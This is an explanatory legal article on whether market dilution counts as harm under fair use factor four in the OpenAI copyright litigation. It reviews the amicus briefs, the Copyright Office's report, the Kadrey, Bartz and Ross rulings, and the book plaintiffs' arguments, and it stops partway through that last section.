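# Market dilution as fair use harm: the amicus briefs in the OpenAI copyright litigation

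## What is the OpenAI copyright case about, and what does fair use ask about markets?

*In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* is a group of lawsuits in which authors and news publishers accuse OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its partner Microsoft of infringing copyright by training language models on their books and articles without permission. Judge Sidney H. Stein of the federal trial court in Manhattan (the Southern District of New York) is hearing all the suits under docket number 25-md-3143. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that the copying was fair use, a US defence that permits some unlicensed copying. The law professor Matthew Sag writes in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* that the ruling will be the first on whether such copying is fair use in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes New York, and the first anywhere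 on the claims of news publishers.

Part of the dispute is about market dilution, the sales that authors and publishers may lose to new works that copy none of their wording. Language models write novels and news stories quickly and cheaply, and enough of these could draw readers away from the plaintiffs' work. Courts have not settled whether copyright law counts this loss as harm. A California judge suggested in *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) that it could. The plaintiffs in New York rely on his remarks, and OpenAI says he was wrong.

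### The parties and the timetable

The book plaintiffs are thirteen well-known authors, the Authors Guild (the oldest and largest professional organisation for published writers in the United States) and related companies that own rights in the authors' books. The authors include David Baldacci, John Grisham, George R.R. Martin and Jodi Picoult. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) counts 212 books in the suit, most of them fiction, while the Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) covers 194. The plaintiffs also want to represent a class of other authors whose books OpenAI or Microsoft downloaded or reproduced. The court had not certified that class as of 20 November 2026 (Kang, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2026).

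The book cases concern seven OpenAI models: GPT-3 (2020), GPT-3.5, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-4o mini (2024). OpenAI's newer reasoning and agent systems are not at issue, so the court will judge how OpenAI trained models that are now two to six years old.

The two sides dispute nearly every detail of that training but agree on the outline. OpenAI gathers an enormous amount of text and feeds the model short excerpts from it. Given the words "drink red wine with", the model predicts the next word. A program then compares the prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical values that produce its predictions. After millions of repetitions, the model can write new text. Assembling and processing the training text involves copying it, often whole works at a time. The training text for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 included books from Library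 Genesis, a pirate site. OpenAI says it trained none of the other five models on downloads from there.

The five news plaintiffs are The New York Times; the Daily News group of eight regional papers, including the *Chicago Tribune* and *Denver Post*; Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, PCMag and Mashable; the Center for Investigative Reporting, which operates *Mother Jones*; and The Intercept.

The litigation began in 2023. The *Joint Initial Case Management Conference Statement* (2025) lists three California author suits with 2023 docket numbers: Tremblay, Silverman and Chabon. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) dates the Authors Guild's suit to September of that year and the Times's to December. On 13 September 2024, the court joined the Times and Daily News cases, according to the law firm McKool Smith. In April 2025, a dozen similar cases came together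 in Judge Stein's court as multidistrict litigation, in which one judge handles pretrial work for related suits from different parts of the country. Ziff Davis sued that month.

On 4 September 2026 all the parties moved for summary judgment, a ruling a judge can give without trial when no material fact is genuinely in dispute. OpenAI filed one motion against the authors and another against the news publishers, and both groups of plaintiffs filed motions of their own. Microsoft's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) set out its case against the authors. Oppositions followed on 23 October. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports OpenAI's, and Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports the publishers'. Outside groups had until 30 October to submit their views, and the parties' last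 briefs were due on 6 November.

Judge Stein has not ruled, and no date for oral argument has appeared. According to the most recent source, the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), last updated on 24 November, the briefing is complete and the court will schedule a hearing before deciding. When the motions came in, Axios expected, in *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*, a ruling within months on whether the case, or key portions of it, should go to trial in 2027.

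### What the figure of 10.8 million counts

According to OpenAI's brief in the news cases, as reported by the marketing trade site PPC Land, the five news plaintiffs have together identified more than 10.8 million "asserted works", meaning works they are suing over. No court has found that OpenAI copied that many articles.

OpenAI says the plaintiffs' own experts contend that only 6.3 million of the works were used in training, and it argues that there is no evidence the remaining 4.5 million or so were copied at all. PPC Land combines the two numbers in its opening lines, reporting that the publishers have counted 10.8 million articles "taken". The publishers are also suing over other stages, such as the acquisition of articles and the answers that chatbots give, so their case is not limited to the works used in training.

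The Times accounts for more than half of the total, with 6,030,928 asserted articles dated from 1928 to 2024. The news-case version of OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) emphasizes that over 95 per cent of them appeared before OpenAI existed, and two-thirds before 1981. The news plaintiffs' works include sports results from July 1941 and a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics. Their age matters to market harm because it is hard to identify any sales that a 1941 list of results could still have lost.

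The publishers are asking Judge Stein to decide only some of the 10.8 million claims now. The Times and the Daily News group want judgment on articles where at least 80 per cent of the three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a run of sixteen words. Ziff Davis uses a different test. Claims that don't meet these tests would go to a jury. The 10.8 million claims don't include the 212 books or any others that a certified class would add.

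### The four factors and the burden of proof

Section 107 of the US Copyright Act lists four things that a court must consider when a defendant pleads fair use:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the defendant used, and how substantial that part was;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

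Judges weigh the fair use factors together. The Supreme Court said in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) that the list is not exhaustive and that some factors may matter more in some settings than in others.

The dispute over the first factor is mostly about whether training is "transformative", meaning that its purpose or character differs from the original's. OpenAI says the authors wrote books for people to read, whereas it used them to extract statistical patterns of language. The book plaintiffs say it used them to build a product that writes competing books. The second factor tends to protect a novel more strongly than a table of snowfall figures. On the third, copying entire works seems to weigh against the defendants. However, the Second Circuit held in *Google Books* (2015), which allowed Google to scan millions of books for a search tool, that the amount copied matters less than the amount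 the public can then see.

Dilution falls under the fourth fair use factor. In 2024, the Second Circuit called that factor "undoubtedly the single most important element of fair use" in a case that publishers won against the Internet Archive, a digital library. The Authors Guild quotes this line. OpenAI instead stresses how closely factor four depends on factor one, because a copy made for a very different purpose is less likely to replace the original. Under factor four, courts look beyond the defendant's own conduct and consider what would happen to the market if everyone did the same thing without restriction. They may also weigh the copying's public benefits.

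The burden of proof could matter a lot if the evidence of harm is thin. Fair use is an affirmative defence, so the defendants have to raise and prove it. OpenAI accepts this but says, citing the Internet Archive case, that the copyright owner must first identify a legally cognizable market that the use has harmed. According to PPC Land, the news plaintiffs want the defendants to prove that there is no harm to any existing or potential market. Each side can therefore argue that ambiguous figures for book sales or web traffic should count against the other.

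Under *Google v. Oracle*, fair use is a mixed question of fact and law, and the court makes the final judgement. Judge Stein can decide without a trial whether factor four covers dilution, because that is a point of law. If there is a genuine factual dispute about whether dilution has happened to these plaintiffs, and he thinks the answer could change the outcome, that part of the case could go to a jury.

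### Expression, ideas and three kinds of loss

Copyright protects an author's expression, meaning her particular wording and creative choices, but leaves ideas, facts, style and genre free for anyone to use. The Supreme Court said in *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003) that every idea, theory and fact in a work becomes available to the public at the moment of publication. The Constitution lets Congress grant copyrights to promote "the Progress of Science and useful Arts", and later writers could make little progress if the first person to report an event or try out a plot could stop everyone else from doing the same. Judge Stein has already applied this distinction in the news cases, writing in a 2025 opinion that two works are not substantially similar, as a matter of law, when they share only general facts and ideas.

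The line between protected expression and unprotected facts is clear enough for a newspaper's weather report but less clear for what a language model takes from a novel. The Authors Guild says training encodes the books' word choice, syntax, turns of phrase and characters, which it describes as protected. OpenAI says its models learn broad linguistic patterns and common facts, which nobody owns.

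A copyright owner can also lose money in ways the law does not count. Lawyers call the losses it does count cognizable harm. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the Supreme Court gave the standard example of a loss that doesn't count, a parody so effective that people lose interest in the original. The original's author loses money, as she would after a harsh review, but copyright offers no remedy because readers did not take the parody as a substitute for her work.

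Suppose, then, that a romance novelist finds OpenAI trained a model on all of her books, and that she complains of three losses.

A novelist's first complaint is that the model reproduces her book. If readers can get her chapters from ChatGPT, they don't need to buy them. This is direct substitution, in which the defendant's use reduces demand for her work by supplying her own protected expression, and everyone in the case agrees that factor four covers it. They disagree about whether it happens on a significant scale. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for text from the 212 books and found fourteen instances of verbatim or nearly verbatim copying, the longest of them 122 words. The plaintiffs reviewed a larger, overlapping set of 108 million conversations and found 31. Their expert then used more than 5.3 million prompts to try to make the models reproduce the books,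 and got at most 1,899 consecutive words, from Martin's *A Game of Thrones*, or about 0.6 per cent of that book. The plaintiffs maintain that the models do reproduce their work for users, though most of their evidence is redacted in the public version of their brief. Based on the public figures, a novelist would have trouble tracing lost sales to copied chapters.

The second complaint is that OpenAI should have paid her for a licence to train on her books. This complaint doesn't depend on the model's output, since she would be owed the same fee even if nobody ever asked the model for a love story. The difficulty is that the argument is circular. No fair user pays a fee, so if the missing fee were enough to show harm, factor four would go against every fair user. OpenAI relies on this objection. The book plaintiffs reply that AI companies already license books for training, and they cite a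 1994 decision, *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, in which the Second Circuit pointed a company photocopying journal articles to the licensing schemes that existed at the time.

In the third complaint, thousands of people ask a model for a romance with a brooding duke and a sensible governess, and they sell the results. These books copy none of her sentences or characters, but readers have limited money and time, so some buy the new books instead of hers and her sales fall. Of the three complaints, only this one is about market dilution. Briefs on the other side have used much the same example. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, imagines readers who choose AI-assisted romances over *Bridgerton* and says, in a passage that Kang quotes, that *Bridgerton*'s author, Julia Quinn, "has no right under copyright law to prevent these competing books".

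The novelist's third complaint goes beyond an objection to competition because OpenAI copied her books whole to train the model. Her loss, however, comes from books that users later made with the model, and those books contain none of her expression. The plaintiffs emphasize the copying during training, while OpenAI emphasizes the absence of copying in the new books. Much of the legal argument is about whether factor four can count such a loss when the competing books don't use her protected expression.

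The book plaintiffs also allege a simpler loss, that OpenAI took copies from Library Genesis that it could have bought. That claim concerns how OpenAI got the books and doesn't depend on what its models write.

News is harder to classify because a chatbot's answer may save someone a visit to a particular article while repeating only its facts. Such an answer is neither a copy of the article nor a large number of competing ones. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, puts such cases in a separate category, "indirect expressive substitution", and says that they may count in appropriate circumstances, though he rejects dilution. The terms are easy to confuse because OpenAI and others use "indirect substitution" to mean dilution.

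### Fifty-six briefs

Someone who is not a party to a case can file an amicus brief, or friend-of-the-court brief, with the court's permission. Albanese (2026), in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, reports that the court had received 52 by the 30 October deadline, with 26 supporting the plaintiffs, 18 supporting the defendants and eight supporting neither. Judge Stein accepted 56 on 6 November. Kang counts 29 of these for the plaintiffs, 19 for the defendants and eight for neither, and thinks the total is probably a record for a copyright case at the trial level. The US government filed a separate statement in support of OpenAI on 3 September.

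At least 44 of the 56 briefs discuss market dilution, and only the question of a licensing market drew more comment. These figures and the final division by side come from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that filed a brief for the defendants. Kang, who reports them, works for Authors Alliance, which also filed for the defendants. There is little reason to doubt the division by side, which is close to what Albanese found a few days earlier. The count of 44 depends more on judgement, since someone had to decide how much a brief must say about dilution to count as discussing it. It includes briefs that attack the theory as well as those that support it.

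There are writers' organisations on both sides. The Writers Guilds and PEN America support the plaintiffs, as do publishers' associations and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. Authors Alliance, an authors' organisation that wants broad fair use, supports the defendants, along with technology trade groups and the American Library Association.

"Neither party" is also a loose label. Sag filed under it, yet he argues that training is highly transformative and calls dilution a losing theory. OpenAI included his brief among the 20 filings in its favour that it excerpted on 30 October (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. The Creative Artists Agency, a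 talent agency, joined a brief that advocates no outcome but argues that licences for AI training are workable. Hendrix notes that this argument favours the plaintiffs.

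## Where did the market dilution theory come from, and what have courts said about it?

Market dilution is a recent theory. The US Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress on them, set it out in May 2025. That June, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California developed it at length in his ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Two days earlier, Judge William Alsup of the same court had dismissed much the same argument in a single paragraph of *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025).

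The theory is also called "indirect substitution", a slightly older name that comes from an opponent, Matthew Sag. He distinguished direct from indirect substitution in a 2024 *Fordham Law Review* article. Chhabria borrowed the distinction but rejected Sag's conclusion that a model's output matters under factor four only if the output itself infringes.

### The Copyright Office's report

On 9 May 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office released *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, a report on whether AI companies may train models on copyrighted works without permission. Its dilution argument depends on the volume of AI output. In a passage quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the Office reasoned that if thousands of AI-written romance novels reach the market, readers will probably buy fewer of the human-written romances on which the model trained. IPWatchdog, in *Copyright Office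 Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025), pointed out that the theory would probably cover imitation of an author's style even without "substantial similarity", the test courts use to decide whether one work infringes another.

The Office had little authority to cite. It called the subject "uncharted territory", and IPWatchdog noted that federal courts had not tested the theory. The main support was the statute, which tells courts to consider the "effect" of a use on the market and doesn't say that the effect must come from copied wording. This is a fair reading, but the word "effect" can't settle by itself which losses matter, because it would also count losses from the parodies that *Campbell* excludes.

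The rest of the report is mixed for AI companies. The Office refused to treat training as inherently transformative, and it rejected the claim that training is "non-expressive" when the finished model writes expressive work. But it accepted that many models may need to train on entire works, and that this copying could be reasonable where the purpose is transformative. The Office presented dilution as another harm for courts to weigh, not as a reason to condemn all training.

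The Office labelled the report a "pre-publication version" and promised a final one soon, "without any substantive changes expected", according to Sidley's *Generative AI Meets Copyright Scrutiny*. Less than 24 hours after the release, the Trump administration dismissed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter. No final version had appeared by July 2025, as HHR Art Law noted in *Sneak Peak Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report* (2025), and the copy on the Office's website carries the pre-publication label. The law firm Manatt, in *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training*, thought the report's legal weight was unclear but expected it to have some persuasive authority. That authority has probably shrunk, because the US government told Judge Stein in September 2026 that dilution does not count.

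### Why Judge Chhabria thought dilution could matter

Chhabria reached a similar position seven weeks after the Office did, without citing its report. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* were thirteen authors, most of them novelists, including Sarah Silverman, Junot Díaz and Andrew Sean Greer. Meta had downloaded at least 666 copies of their books from pirate collections as training data for its Llama models. Chhabria ruled against the authors, but he writes in the first three pages of his forty-page opinion that training on protected works without permission will probably be illegal in most cases.

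He reasons that copyright exists to preserve people's incentive to create, so fair use doesn't normally excuse copying that greatly reduces what authors can earn. AI-written books can take sales directly from human authors, and they can also flood an online shop and make any one book harder to find. If authors expect to earn less as a result, fewer of them will write.

Meta responded that non-infringing output cannot be a harm under factor four. Chhabria wrote, "But that can't be right." The Supreme Court had said in *Campbell* that the only relevant harm is market substitution, and in his view a reader who buys a model's romance novel instead of a human's is substituting one for the other. A parody or a bad review, by contrast, does not substitute for the book.

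In Chhabria's account, indirect substitution always counted as a harm in principle, but it had never decided a fair use case because the losses were too small. Earlier cases usually compared an original with one later work, and a single novel that is somewhat like another takes few sales from it, so courts could tolerate the loss. Digital tools such as Google Books could at most show people parts of the originals, but a language model can generate millions of new works. He thought that refusing to consider the harm now, just because it had not come up before, would ignore the Supreme Court's instruction to apply fair use flexibly when technology changes.

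Meta also relied on two older decisions from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In *Sega v. Accolade* and *Sony v. Connectix*, companies copied a console maker's code to learn how it worked, then sold products that competed with the console maker's own. The court allowed the copying. Chhabria replied that those companies had used only the functional parts of the code, whereas a language model writes better because it has trained on authors' creative expression. In his view, a model that learns statistical patterns in word choice, word order and syntax is learning from expression, because people use these to express ideas.

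He agreed with Meta that training was "highly transformative", so the authors had to win "decisively" on factor four to win the case. He expected that dilution would often let plaintiffs do so. The test he took from *Campbell* requires a "substantially adverse" effect on the potential market, but he did not say how much dilution would be enough, or whether a novelist who loses 5% of her sales would meet the test. The amount matters because, on his theory, indirect substitution can defeat fair use only when there is a lot of it.

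### Which works he thought more exposed

Chhabria expected dilution to hurt some authors more than others. He thought models could do great harm to the market for news, because readers mostly want a clear and accurate account of what happened. He said much the same of gardening guides. He thought ordinary romance and spy novels were also at risk, as were lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson, though probably not Robert Caro's celebrated *Master of the Senate*. He doubted that *The Catcher in the Rye* would lose readers, and he was unsure about memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them.

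In each example, the harm depends on how much readers care about the particular author. Chhabria supposed that people who want a book by Agatha Christie won't accept a machine's imitation, but that the imitations might stop "the next Agatha Christie" from being noticed or from selling enough to keep writing. He added in a footnote that famous authors do not have weaker copyrights than obscure ones. The two groups' books sell in different markets, and AI-written books may affect one market and not another.

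This is awkward for the book plaintiffs in New York. John Grisham, George R.R. Martin and Jodi Picoult are among the best-known living novelists, the group Chhabria thought least exposed. The writers he worried about are more likely to be in the class that the plaintiffs want to represent. The news publishers fit his account better, but a model can easily replace a news story because so much of the story's value lies in facts that nobody owns. Chhabria saw part of this problem and replied that the law still protects how a journalist expresses the facts. That is true, but a reader who wanted only the facts and got them from a model has not received anything the journalist owned.

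Chhabria's opening discussion was prediction, and he said it rested largely on his "general understanding" of AI models. He also said that courts cannot decide cases on general understandings.

### Why Meta won anyway

The authors had hardly argued dilution, and did not mention it in their complaint or their own motion for summary judgment. They relied instead on two arguments that Chhabria called "clear losers". The first was that Llama could reproduce their text, but no expert had got it to produce more than fifty words from any of their books. The second was that Meta should have paid for a licence, which he rejected as circular.

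The plaintiffs' only evidence of dilution was a few paragraphs in one expert's report, which mentioned articles about AI-written books "flooding Amazon". Chhabria found that this evidence left important questions unanswered. Nobody had shown that Llama, as opposed to some other model, could write such books. The expert did not say what the Amazon books were, or whether they competed with Silverman's comic memoir or Rachel Louise Snyder's study of domestic violence. The plaintiffs also offered no estimate of the effect on sales and no comparison with a world in which developers could not copy their books.

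Meta's expert had looked at sales of the authors' books after the release of Llama 3 and found no discernible effect. The study covered only a short period, and Chhabria accepted that it did not rule out later harm. Meta bore the burden of proof, but he held that when a defendant produces evidence of no harm and the plaintiff answers with speculation, factor four favors the defendant.

The authors asked Chhabria to infer the harm, as the Second Circuit had done when publishers sued the Internet Archive, but he refused. The Internet Archive gave people free copies of whole books, so a court had to infer only that some of those people would otherwise have paid. To infer dilution, a court would have to suppose that people will use Llama to write books, that readers will choose those books over human-written ones and over these authors' books in particular, and that Llama writes them better because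 it was trained on copyrighted work. Chhabria thought much of this likely, and he conceded that his ruling "may be in significant tension with reality".

He did not set a high standard for future plaintiffs, at least for getting past summary judgment. He wrote that if the authors had produced "any evidence" that a jury could use to find in their favour on dilution, factor four would have had to go to a jury.

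### Why opponents call the passage dicta

Lawyers almost immediately called Chhabria's discussion of dilution dicta, meaning remarks that a court did not need to make to reach its result. They included Goodwin, in *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025), and ChatGPT Is Eating the World, in *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025). The label seems right. Meta won because the authors had no evidence of dilution, and it would also have won if Chhabria had decided that dilution never counts.

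Meta had argued that dilution is irrelevant as a matter of law, and Chhabria rejected that argument before he turned to the evidence. The two sides had debated the point at a hearing, and he gave reasons for his decision. Still, he could have left the question open and ruled for Meta in a few lines. The U.S. Copyright Office is cautious about how far he went, and its summary of *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* describes indirect substitution as "potentially cognizable".

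Chhabria wrote that the decision did not establish that Meta's training was lawful. It also bound only the thirteen authors who sued, because the case was not a class action.

### Judge Alsup's contrary ruling in Bartz

In *Bartz*, the novelist Andrea Bartz and two non-fiction writers, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Judge Alsup held that training on the books and scanning the purchased ones were fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. He sent the claim over the pirated copies to trial.

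The authors argued that training would cause "an explosion" of works competing with theirs, such as rival accounts of the same events and rival examples of compelling fiction. Alsup had already noted that Claude could help weaker writers produce books in the same categories as the plaintiffs' and of equal quality. He assumed the explosion would happen but held that the resulting loss did not count against fair use. He wrote that the authors might as well complain that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing works. Citing *Sega*, he said the purpose of the Copyright Act is to advance original works, "not to protect authors against competition".

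Alsup's comparison to schoolchildren comes near the end of the order, but it builds on his earlier discussion of factor one. There he reasoned that people read books, remember them and draw on them when they write. They may have to pay to get a book, but he thought it "unthinkable" to charge them again each time they use what they learned from it. In his view, someone who memorized the modern classics and wrote in a blend of their styles would not infringe. He saw training as the same kind of activity, so he considered the books that resulted to be simply new books, whose authors were free to compete.

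According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, Judge Alsup "declined to recognize" this harm. His view is more plausibly part of the holding than Chhabria's, because he assumed there would be a flood of competing books and still decided factor four for Anthropic. But he gave the question only one paragraph, and the plaintiffs seem to have argued it only in general terms. He also stressed that they had not alleged that Claude gave users any infringing text, and said the case would have been different if they had.

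### Where the two judges part

The judges agree on more than their sharp tone toward each other suggests. Both thought training highly transformative, held that authors have no right to licence fees for it, and accepted that a developer may reasonably copy a whole book. More surprisingly, they also agree that developers value books for their creative expression. Alsup accepted that Anthropic valued the plaintiffs' books for this reason and that customers wanted Claude to write as well as the plaintiffs did.

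Alsup and Chhabria disagree on a question of law, whether factor four covers dilution at all. Alsup says it does not, while Chhabria says it does if the loss is large enough. The rest of their disagreement follows from this, including how they treat evidence. Alsup could assume the explosion of books because it made no difference to his answer, but Chhabria wanted proof of it because it could decide the case under his reading.

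Alsup and Chhabria also read *Sega* differently. Alsup takes it to mean that copyright doesn't shield anyone from competition by original work, while Chhabria confines it to rivals who copied code for its functional elements. Chhabria's distinction is real, and it means that *Sega* doesn't compel Alsup's result. But it doesn't show that competition from a book becomes a copyright harm because the tool that wrote it learned from expression. Alsup would answer that copyright leaves the skills a model acquires, such as grammar, composition and style, free for everyone to use.

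Chhabria rejected Alsup's comparison to teaching schoolchildren to write. He wrote that such teaching is "not remotely like" building a product with which one person can generate countless competing books, and that the comparison was no basis for "blowing off the most important factor". He is right about the practical difference, since a class of children could not produce books on that scale. But Alsup was comparing the kind of loss, not its size. Someone who thinks a novelist has no legal complaint when one former pupil outsells her may reasonably ask why she would have one when a million do. Chhabria's best reply is that copyright exists mainly to encourage people to write, so it fails if competition makes them stop, whether or not any single competitor did wrong.

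### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The Third Circuit became the first appeals court to rule on whether AI training can be fair use on 29 September 2026, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The panel ruled against the AI company in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, in an opinion by Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026).

Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that took lawyers' questions in ordinary English and returned relevant passages from court opinions. To train it, Ross hired a contractor that wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a question and several passages labelled from great to irrelevant. The contractor based many of the questions on headnotes, the short statements of legal points that editors at Thomson Reuters write for its research service, Westlaw. Ross advertised its product as an alternative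 to Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms switched.

In *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc*, the trial judge, Bibas (2025), had decided factor four for Thomson Reuters. He found that Ross meant to build a market substitute for Westlaw, and he also counted the effect on a potential market for AI training data. The Third Circuit affirmed. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", explaining that Ross had "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

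The market harm in *Ross* came from one rival product aimed at the plaintiff's own customers, not from a flood of new works. Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's system was not generative AI and created no new expression. Thomson Reuters had told the court, "This is not a generative AI case", according to Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*. Alsup had made the same distinction in *Bartz* when the plaintiffs there cited Bibas's decision.

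The case may still help supporters of dilution indirectly. Ross's users never saw the headnotes, only passages from judicial opinions, which nobody owns, and Bibas had decided factor three for Ross for that reason. Yet Thomson Reuters's lost business still counted against Ross, which is hard to reconcile with a strict rule that factor four covers only output containing the plaintiff's protected expression. A defendant such as OpenAI can reply that Ross copied the headnotes to build a tool that served the same purpose as Westlaw, while a general-purpose language model has many uses besides writing novels. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) gives the rightsholders' view in its title. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use.

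Outside groups also filed briefs about dilution in April and August 2026 in two other northern California cases: *Concord Music v. Anthropic*, which music publishers brought over song lyrics, and *In re Mosaic LLM*, which authors brought. No ruling on the theory in either case was known as of early December.

### What binds the New York court

Neither these decisions nor the Copyright Office's report, which is advisory, binds Judge Stein. As a federal trial judge in Manhattan, he must follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit. The Third Circuit's rulings bind trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, among other places, so he can treat *Ross* as persuasive or ignore it. *Kadrey* and *Bartz* come from trial judges, whose opinions don't bind even other judges on the same court. Those two judges sit on the same court and disagreed within a week of each other.

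The argument over dicta therefore has limited importance. Chhabria's discussion is dicta, but Stein would be free to adopt or reject it even if it were a holding. He must follow Second Circuit precedents, which both sides say support them, but none of those cases involved a machine that writes new books.

Both sides can cite *Kadrey*, the defendants for its result, since Meta won, and the plaintiffs for its reasoning. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a rightsholders' group, argues in its New York brief that the defendants' reliance on *Kadrey* and *Bartz* is "misplaced". The New York plaintiffs also had an advantage over Silverman and her co-plaintiffs, because they filed their motions fourteen months after Chhabria had listed the evidence he wanted to see.

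## How do the plaintiffs and the briefs supporting them argue that dilution counts?

The book plaintiffs set out their case for dilution in the memorandum supporting their own motion for summary judgment. Nelson (2026), in the *Class Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law*, writes as their lead counsel and leans heavily on Judge Chhabria's opinion in *Kadrey*. His argument has five parts:

1. Congress told courts to consider how a use affects the market for a work, or its value, and did not limit how that effect may come about.
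2. Courts must ask what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did.
3. OpenAI's models can write competing books because OpenAI copied the authors' books.
4. A model can produce unlimited numbers of books at almost no cost, which no human competitor can do.
5. Copyright exists to give people a financial reason to write, and this competition weakens that reason.

For much of this he cites the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit, whose decisions bind Judge Stein. But those cases were about uses of all or part of the plaintiff's own work, not new works that contain none of it. To rely on them, he has to show that the courts' reasoning applies beyond the facts of those cases.

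### The market for a work, or its value

Under factor four, courts consider the effect of a use on "the potential market for or value of the copyrighted work". Nelson takes this to include sales an author loses to AI-written books. The Copyright Office read the statute the same way, but the wording only allows courts to count dilution and doesn't require them to.

Nelson has more difficulty with the singular "work". He writes that AI-generated content is "diluting the market for books across the board", but a general fall in book sales would not show that any of the 194 books in his motion had lost readers. Sales of human-written novels could fall by 5 per cent while John Grisham's sales stayed the same.

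Music publishers have tried to get round this problem in *Concord v. Anthropic*, the California case about song lyrics. Complete Music Update (2026) reports that they read Chhabria as allowing a copyright owner to show harm to a whole category of works, such as lyrics. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) and the National Music Publishers' Association supported them in an amicus brief, and both groups have since filed for the plaintiffs in New York. This reading would make dilution much easier to prove, but the statute refers to "the copyrighted work", not to a type of work. A judge could still use evidence about a category to infer what probably happened to a typical book in it.

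The authors might be able to use the word "value" to argue for harm beyond lost sales. A film studio might pay less for the rights to a thriller if it could get a hundred similar plots cheaply, even if the thriller sold as well as before. Nelson quotes the word but does not develop the point.

### If every developer did the same

In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court asked what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread. *The Nation* had printed about 300 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs, and *Time* had cancelled a deal to publish an excerpt. The Court asked this again in *Campbell*, and the Second Circuit now asks it routinely. Nelson answers that if every developer trained on books without paying, authors would have to compete with AI-written books for sales, and no developer would need to buy a training licence.

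The question matters most when one defendant's copying does little harm alone. In *Texaco*, a researcher's photocopies of eight articles cost the journal almost nothing, but the same practice across an industry would have cost it a lot. The book plaintiffs could use the question similarly. One weakness in *Kadrey* was that nobody had shown that Llama, rather than some other model, could write the books supposedly flooding Amazon. If a court has to consider all unlicensed training together, it may matter less which model wrote which book. Meta and Anthropic have also trained on books without permission, so this is hardly hypothetical. But Chhabria took his test from the same sentence of *Campbell* and still wanted evidence about Llama.

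Multiplying the conduct increases the amount of harm but doesn't change the kind of harm. A thousand savage parodies could wipe out demand for a song, and the loss still wouldn't count under copyright law. Asking what would happen if the conduct were multiplied therefore helps the authors only if competition from books that copy nothing already counts as harm.

Nelson also quotes *Harper & Row*, under which plaintiffs need only show that widespread use would "adversely affect" the potential market. He applies this standard to OpenAI's downloads from pirate sites, where it fits well because sales would fall if everyone took books for free. To apply it to dilution, he would have to address the later case *Campbell*, where the standard is a "substantially adverse" effect.

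### From copied books to competing books

Competitors don't normally copy an author's whole book to compete with her, but the authors say OpenAI did. Nelson argues that a model trained on better prose writes better prose, and that OpenAI wanted books for this reason. OpenAI trained its first language model, GPT-1, only on 7,000 books. One employee wrote that a model's performance is "determined by your dataset, nothing else". Anthropic, a competitor, valued books as examples of "writing that an editor would approve of".

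The authors also quote Tarun Gogineni, whom OpenAI hired in 2022 to improve its models' writing. According to Nelson, Gogineni thought the models were already "very very good at writing stories", knew they would displace authors, and considered this "acceptable economic disruption". In 2025, nearly two years after George R.R. Martin sued OpenAI, Gogineni tweeted that his "research mission" was for GPT to write the last two books of Martin's *A Song of Ice and Fire*.

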